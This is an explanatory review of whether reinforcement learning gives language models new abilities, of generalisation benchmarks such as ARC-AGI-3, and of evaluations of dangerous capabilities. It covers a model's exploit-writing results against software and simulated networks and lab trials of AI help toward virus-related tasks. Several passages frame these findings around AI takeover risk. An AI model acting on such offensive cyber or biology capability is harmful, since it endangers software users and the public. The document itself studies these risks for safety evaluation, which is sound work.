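Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that it can. They train for more steps on a broad range of tasks and periodically reset the penalty for moving away from the starting model. After a reset, the penalty measures distance from a more recent version, so the model can move further over the whole run. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's gains came on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, which the base model did poorly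 on.

That could reconcile the two papers, because a model can hardly show a new ability on problems it already solves within a few hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues had also removed the penalty from the runs in the table above, so the penalty cannot explain why those runs did not expand the range of problems the model could solve.

Later tests on ordinary mathematics have mostly agreed with Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when allowed 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical lessons from reinforcement learning, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The trained model solved 19, none of them among the ten that the base model had missed. The team cancelled a longer run because of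 this result, but acknowledged that they had not tested ProRL's recipe.

### Combining known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tried to avoid the problem of what a base model already knows by inventing skills it could not have met. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reordering or filtering it, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". The experiment had two stages:

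1. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned what each function does. The team showed it the definitions while it produced worked solutions, then trained it on the correct ones with the definitions removed.
2. The model practised on new problems that gave only the functions' names. Some versions practised single functions, and others practised pairs in which the output of one function became the input of the next.

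In the second stage, the team compared reinforcement learning with *rejection fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions. They left some functions out of this stage and tested the model on combinations of them.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
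| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning on pairs also solved about 15% of problems that combined four functions. It had never practised combining the functions used in the test, so it could not have succeeded by memorising pairs. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills, but had practised combining only string functions, solved 35% of the three-level Countdown problems.

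The new skill was far from complete. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time and combined them perfectly would get about 73% of the three-function problems right. Yuan and colleagues also started with a model that had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, where nested functions are common, so it may already have partly learned how to combine functions, even though these particular ones were new.

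### A test with known pretraining

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed that uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on data they generated from an artificial grammar, whose rules replace one string of letters with another. For example, the rules replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model learned to make only one replacement at a time, in long chains.

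During reinforcement learning, the model had to shrink a long string to a particular letter, and the reward depended only on the final letter and the format. The team limited each solution to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve harder problems one replacement at a time, so the model needed shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 training steps and overtook single replacements around step 12,500, so a short run would have missed most of this change.

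Rejection fine-tuning did better than GRPO at first, then stopped improving. It trained the model to copy whole successful solutions, including any invalid steps. GRPO also trained on failed attempts, which made the invalid steps common in those attempts less likely. This difference may help explain why rejection fine-tuning did so badly in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested a much larger model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems too long for step-by-step work, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasingly difficult levels. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied one kind of shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required.

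These are the clearest examples of reinforcement learning adding something the starting model almost never produced. However, many of the problems were hard because of the token limit. The model learned to compress a procedure whose steps it already knew, which is a smaller achievement than discovering the steps.

### When reinforcement learning adds something

Different starting points explain some of the disagreement between these experiments. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that practised problems with three to five parts improved substantially if it had first trained on worked examples with two parts, but not at all if it had learned only the separate skills. Yuan and colleagues' model managed without worked examples of combinations, perhaps because it practised on easier, two-part problems and solved some of them by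 chance. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning adds most when problems are at the edge of what a model can do and pretraining has left room for improvement.

The results of reinforcement learning also depend on what the model learned earlier. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often string-shortening replacements appeared in the pretraining data, and how often several appeared in a row. Without long enough sequences of replacements in the data, the model did not reliably develop shortcuts, even when individual replacements were just as common. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly sharpened existing abilities when the model had already been trained on correct solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning was applied directly to the pretrained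 model, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved.

The practice problems also have to require the new skill. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results for single functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems into pairs, where solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary training. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

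Even suitable practice can leave gaps in what a model learns. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) followed a model as it learned Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model succeeded with more numbers than it had practised on and with new arrangements of the calculation, but it still struggled with some lopsided arrangements.

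Some results remain hard to reconcile. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, taught models to write programs that transform grids of numbers. The models learned from worked examples to combine two operations, but only when no single operation could do the same job. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but it made no difference at 256 attempts or more and did not extend the skill to combinations of three or four operations. By contrast, *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to search for information did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. The base model might still overtake it with more attempts, since base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed many more than 16 to catch up.

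On balance, reinforcement learning can add abilities by combining skills a model already has, but many ordinary training runs mainly make existing abilities more reliable. Most of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so they do not show how often large-scale training produces new combinations.

### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

Mathematics and code have checkable answers, but most human work does not, so it matters whether gains in those fields carry over to others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. The type of training predicted whether gains carried over better than the model's size or design did.

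To isolate the cause, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned by supervised fine-tuning, copying full solutions from a stronger model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, which only checked its answers against the correct ones.

| Average score on four tests | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
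| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning produced similar results in mathematics, but on tasks that need little reasoning, supervised fine-tuning more than halved the average score, while reinforcement learning raised it. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

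Reinforcement learning also changed the model less than training it to copy another model's writing did. The model's internal activity and predictions stayed closer to those of the base model, and its word choices changed mainly in logical words such as "but" and "so". A model that learns from its own solutions can keep more of its existing habits.

Some of the apparent transfer may be better use of what the base model already knew. More than half of the total gain on other reasoning tests came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The base model also scored only 10.0 on a test of answering questions in conversation. Such low scores could partly reflect a failure to answer in the expected form. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that short training runs mainly teach a model to structure its answers in ways that bring out existing knowledge.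 But coding accuracy also rose from 29.7 to 40.6 and science accuracy from 42.6 to 57.7, although every practice problem was in mathematics.

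## How well do current systems handle tasks unlike their training?

Experiments on small models show that training can produce abilities the labels didn't specify, but they don't show how far the leading systems of 2026 can go beyond what they learned in training. Testing this requires tasks that are new to the system, and confirming that a task is new is surprisingly hard.

### What makes a task new

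Some tasks are new only to the user. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a rental contract may never have read one, but the chatbot probably trained on thousands. Other tasks are missing from the training objective but common in the data, as lamps were for the scene classifier. Others are missing from the data although their parts are in it, like most of the four-skill combinations in Arora and Goyal's calculation. A task may also be unlike anything in the data, and only success at this kind of task shows that a system can generalise far beyond its training.

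Tasks can be more or less unlike a system's training. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines local generalisation as success on new examples of a known task. Broad generalisation is success across a whole area of activity, including in situations the developers did not foresee. His example is a household robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation is success on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The only examples Chollet knew of in 2019 were people and possibly other intelligent species.

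Chollet also takes into account what a system's developers knew. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. But its programmer knew that type of puzzle and had built in a way to solve it, so in Chollet's view the programmer had solved the test. He uses the term *developer-aware generalisation* for success at tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered before. This is stricter than the usual standard in machine learning, which requires only that the particular example be new to the system.

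### Why outsiders can seldom tell

AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a task was in it. Test questions also leak onto websites that developers later collect for training, a problem known as contamination. For example, GPT-4 did well on a set of cause-and-effect pairs that it had largely memorised.

Keeping the questions secret stops models from memorising them, but developers can still train on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run his tests, describes a simple way to do this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A model invents more tasks of the same type and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, few of the secret questions may differ much from what the model has practised.

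The foundation believes that this has happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. A model receives the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. The prompt did not name the test or explain the colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on that training.

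Practice on one type of test can produce a high score without general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC data. The company reports that it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in the first ARC test with two attempts at each, a score in the range of much larger reasoning models. Training and testing together took just over four hours on a single chip. On the second ARC test, the model solved about 17% of the tasks.

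### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

Chollet's explanation for such cases is that developers can make a system good at almost any particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so its skill at that task is weak evidence of how well it would handle another. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things, but a chess program may have no such abilities.

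He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his formula divides how hard it is to generalise to a set of tasks by the prior knowledge and experience the system needed to master them. If two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, the one that needed less of both counts as more intelligent.

The first ARC test, from 2019, applies this idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. The second test, released in March 2025, uses the same format but needs more steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30.

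Base models did badly on the first test, even as they grew larger. Scores rose once developers trained models to reason at length before answering. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Defining intelligence this way also misses part of the takeover risk, because a system that needed enormous amounts of training to become skilled at breaking into computers would be just as dangerous as one that learned the skill quickly. Efficient learning matters most when a system faces something its developers could not train it for, such as an opponent who changes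 tactics.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

The foundation released its third test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games written by an in-house studio. The screen is a 64×64 grid of coloured cells, and the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

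To keep the games distinct, the studio checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. Only 25 games are public, and the foundation made the private ones harder and unlike the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. For each level it completes, it earns

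S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number taken by a typical successful human tester. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system earns 25% for that level. If it needs 40, it earns about 6%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

Very low scores are therefore easy to misread. A system that completed only the first level of every game would score 6.7% if it took as many actions as a person, and about 0.4% if it took four times as many.

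The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The human baseline, h, then came from the second-best of ten testers. The ARC Prize Foundation later switched to a middle performer among those who completed the level, and Claude Opus 4.6's score went from 0.25% to 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives both models less than half a percent, but scores rose quickly after that.

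| Model | Score on private games, standard test program |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol's score came out, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the test would be out of date by the end of the year if the trend continued. The test was out of date sooner than that. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a different test program.

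The ARC Prize foundation had expected its ARC-AGI-3 test to remain difficult for AI systems for longer. Its paper describes even the latest reasoning models as tied to fields where they have enough background knowledge and can get exact feedback on their answers, with limited ability in new fields. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation admits that it had also expected people to keep their lead in the number of actions needed. At its highest reasoning setting and with the second test program, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Because the median excludes testers who failed the level, the comparison is not biased in Astra's favor.

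Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves it still had to make. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Coding agents handle rare programming languages in a similar way.

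### Why Astra has two scores

To play a game, a model needs a program, called a *harness*, that sends it each screen, carries out its chosen action and determines what it can still read about earlier turns. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model in two harnesses.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps the model's visible replies, which can include notes, but discards its private reasoning after each action. OpenAI found that it also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own products. It keeps the private reasoning between turns and summarises old material when the record gets too long.

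So most of the gap comes from memory. In the standard harness, Astra had to work out parts of the game again on every turn unless it had written them down. The amount of reasoning mattered less than one might expect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Within that harness, it even did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps it wrote more of its thinking into the replies that the harness kept, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

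A score achieved with a harness may not show how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. The foundation's paper describes a harness built around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness's designers had supplied a strategy that worked for some games but not others.

The Provider Adapter is different because it retains reasoning and summarises old material, which is useful for any long task. OpenAI reported that the same two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In response, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the test but allowed general settings that are available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapter also makes Astra's conditions more like those of the human testers, who remembered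 what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with other companies' models, and its 99.9% is better evidence of what people can do with it in practice. Many early reports mistakenly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The headline that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 also relied on a mismatched comparison, because Sol's 38.3% came from the easier public games and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the private ones.

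### Did developers train for the games?

The 99.9% result doesn't show that the games were new to Astra in the strict sense. The format had been public for months when Astra was released, and three of the games had been public for longer. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games without seeing a private one. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude it, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. It also tests commercial models through the companies' own servers, so there is a small risk that the private games leak.

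Some evidence suggests that this kind of training helped Claude Opus 5. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games. The Decoder reports that it scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other leading models, and that its improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on data specific to the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

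ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, but training on many games could also explain part of it. Such training might teach a model to explore, form a theory and test it, which would be useful in other tasks. It might also teach the model tricks that puzzle designers often use. A private test in a quite different format would help distinguish these possibilities, provided nobody had trained models for that format.

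The case for real generalisation is stronger for Astra than for any earlier model, because Astra succeeded on nearly all the private games with few actions. A system that only knew common tricks should have wasted more moves on games designed to be unlike the public ones. Still, ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The result shows that Astra can generalise broadly, in Chollet's sense, across one kind of game, but not that it could run an unfamiliar business.

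### A common factor and an uneven profile

Another way to study generality is to ask whether systems that do well on one test also do well on others. People usually do. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on seemingly unrelated intelligence tests were correlated, and proposed a single general factor, known as g, to explain this.

AI models show something similar. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The index uses the S-shaped curve for capabilities described earlier, giving each model one ability value and each benchmark its own difficulty and steepness. A single ability value per model fits the scores fairly well, even though the benchmarks range from mathematics to coding.

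The number leaves some variation unexplained. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the next most important pattern set Anthropic's Claude models apart. These models were relatively good at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This looks more like a difference in what companies chose to train for than a basic division between kinds of intelligence.

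The same doubt applies to the common factor. If one company has more computing power, data and staff than another, its models may be better at everything because it has trained them for everything. Scores would then rise together even if no skill carried over between fields. As with Chollet's point about chess, a correlation between tests is better evidence of general ability in people, because they have not practised for all of them. Cognizant's small model did well on an ARC test without any of the other abilities that usually accompany such a score.

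Researchers who test AI systems on separate mental abilities find large gaps. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind framework that divides intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. The DeepMind researchers call current models "jagged" because they are better than most people at mathematics or recalling facts, but far worse than average at learning from experience or understanding social situations. They suggest that a system should count as AGI only if it matches the median person in all ten faculties. A team led by Dan Hendrycks, which included Yoshua Bengio, also used ten areas and scored GPT-5 at 57%, where a well-educated adult would score 100%.

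GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and Kahn's article from March 2026, so neither result covers Astra. At least one of the gaps has probably narrowed, since ARC-AGI-3 tests learning from experience within a game. The games don't test social understanding or memories that last for months.

### Longer tasks and open-ended research

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on tasks that took from a few seconds to many hours, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. It then fitted an S-shaped curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

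P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study, h was about an hour, but the length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was only about 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

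The measure has weaknesses that matter more as models improve. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and very long tasks are expensive to write and time. Much of the original set is now too easy for leading models, so their estimates depend on a handful of tasks. Most of the tasks have a clear goal and an automatic score, which real projects often lack. METR found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, although they were improving on those at a similar rate.

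A task's length also doesn't measure its novelty. A job that takes a programmer two days may consist entirely of familiar steps, in which case a long horizon shows that the model can keep going without getting lost. A takeover would require that ability and also the ability to handle steps that nobody had practised.

Research is a better test of this because it aims to find something new. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies in which AI agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to satisfy about their own questions. But both cases fit the foundation's claim that models do best where they can get exact feedback. An agent can run code to see whether it works, but it has no check that simple for whether an experiment answers the question it was meant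 to answer.

### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks today's models are a more extreme version of the first. This would explain why a model can win programming contests and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

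The best evidence against him is Astra's performance in the games. It played private games it had never seen before, without instructions, and usually learned them in fewer actions than people did. A system that could only repeat what it had practised shouldn't be able to do that unless its practice had covered the games very thoroughly.

Sutskever's view is easier to defend if training counts as part of the learning. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read, and may also play any number of practice games. People have a head start from evolution, which Chollet's formula counts as prior knowledge, but nobody knows how to compare that with a training set. By any ordinary measure, people still need far less experience. The drop on the less familiar Witness game and the rejected research also support his view, though both involve models older than Astra.

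Sutskever's claim is less reassuring about takeover than it sounds. The developer trains the system once, before anyone uses it, and every copy then benefits. The relevant comparison in a conflict is how quickly the trained system and the people opposing it learn something new. Astra already learns faster than people in small games with fixed rules. Politics, business and war offer few chances to practise and give slow, ambiguous feedback, so if Sutskever is right, models should lag furthest behind people there.

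## Do dangerous abilities appear untrained, and can they be foreseen?

A model gets much faster and clearer feedback from software than from politics or business, so computer security is a likely place for a dangerous ability to appear early. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that was far better at breaking into software than its predecessor, and said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. If that is right, a developer can create a dangerous ability without choosing to. The developer could still prepare if it predicted the ability, so the accuracy of such predictions matters.

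### Claude Mythos Preview

Large programs contain mistakes, and some let an attacker do things the program should prevent. Finding such a flaw takes a different skill from writing an *exploit*, which is code that uses the flaw to gain some forbidden power over the program.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the new model could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

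The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could find flaws but rarely exploit them. In several hundred attempts, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. They also ran both models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs.

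The Firefox figures come from a simplified copy of part of the browser, without several protections a real attacker would face. But the gap between the two models also appeared on harder tests university researchers built soon afterwards. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws that developers have since fixed, and ExploitBench uses 41 fixed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages.

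| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits in the Firefox experiment | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs completely controlled | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

Anthropic ran its own models on both university tests, although the ExploitBench researchers checked the results and transcripts.

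### How large was the jump?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI had also built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

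AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, completing the same attack in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Both networks were easier targets than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked some common security tools, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

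Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests, most of them about exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch found that they looked equal partly because several comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests that both models had nearly mastered.

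Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much effort. In curl, heavily checked software that several AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

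The evidence for a large jump is therefore strong for exploits and weaker for finding flaws.

### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Carlini and colleagues write that the new abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, because Anthropic reports much higher scores than Opus 4.6's on many benchmarks in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests. Also, a programmer who can work out how code handles unusual input can use that knowledge to repair the code or to attack it.

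But the training data is private, so outsiders can't check the claim, and a model not "explicitly" trained in a skill could still have trained on material that teaches it. Ordinary collections of code are full of security material, such as fixes for old flaws and notes explaining them. Mythos Preview had apparently learned from published attacks too. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs.

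The model can't have memorised flaws that nobody knew about, so it did discover them, but it could have learned the techniques for exploiting them from its training data. Carlini and colleagues say that the techniques were well understood, and that only the particular flaws and the way the model combined the techniques were new. They add that most human experts also reuse known techniques. The new combinations resemble what Arora and Goyal's theory would predict, with a model combining familiar skills in ways its training text never did.

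Training may also have rewarded very similar work. Developers commonly reward a model when its code passes tests, and a working exploit is also code that has to pass a demanding test. A model could get a lot of relevant practice from difficult debugging tasks that never mention an attack.

Anthropic could investigate this by training a second copy without security material and comparing the two. Li and colleagues did something similar when they withheld a quarter of all possible Othello games from one of their models. Doing this with a leading language model would be extremely expensive, and it would be hard to decide where ordinary debugging ends and security begins.

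If Anthropic's account is accurate, the case shows that a developer can give a model a dangerous ability without intending to. It is much weaker evidence that a model can acquire such an ability from unrelated training. That distinction may not help developers much, because they can't easily train a model to be excellent at programming while leaving out the knowledge that makes it good at attacking software. The tests measured what the model could do when researchers told it to attack, not whether it would attack without being told.

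### A trial in a biology laboratory

AI help made much less difference when inexperienced people had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

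The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference.

The models may still have helped a little. In the group with AI help, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI help also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

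So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks. The trial's result is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

Models of about the same age had seemed far more useful on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet, on tasks done at a computer. A table of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for the novices with models.

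### Why laboratory work is different

Someone has to turn a model's knowledge into laboratory work, and much can go wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI help scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices evidently failed to make full use of the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In their trial, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

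Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

The models' advice was also often wrong, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, analysed the participants' conversations. The analysis found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those in the trial. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, since better advice could remove part of the problem.

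Slow feedback could be a more lasting difficulty in biology. A program can quickly confirm many software flaws. When Anthropic's researchers sent Firefox's developers 112 reports of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, all 112 were genuine, because an automatic tool had separated real memory errors from imagined ones. Growing cells, however, takes days, and a failed experiment may have several possible causes, so both people and models get fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

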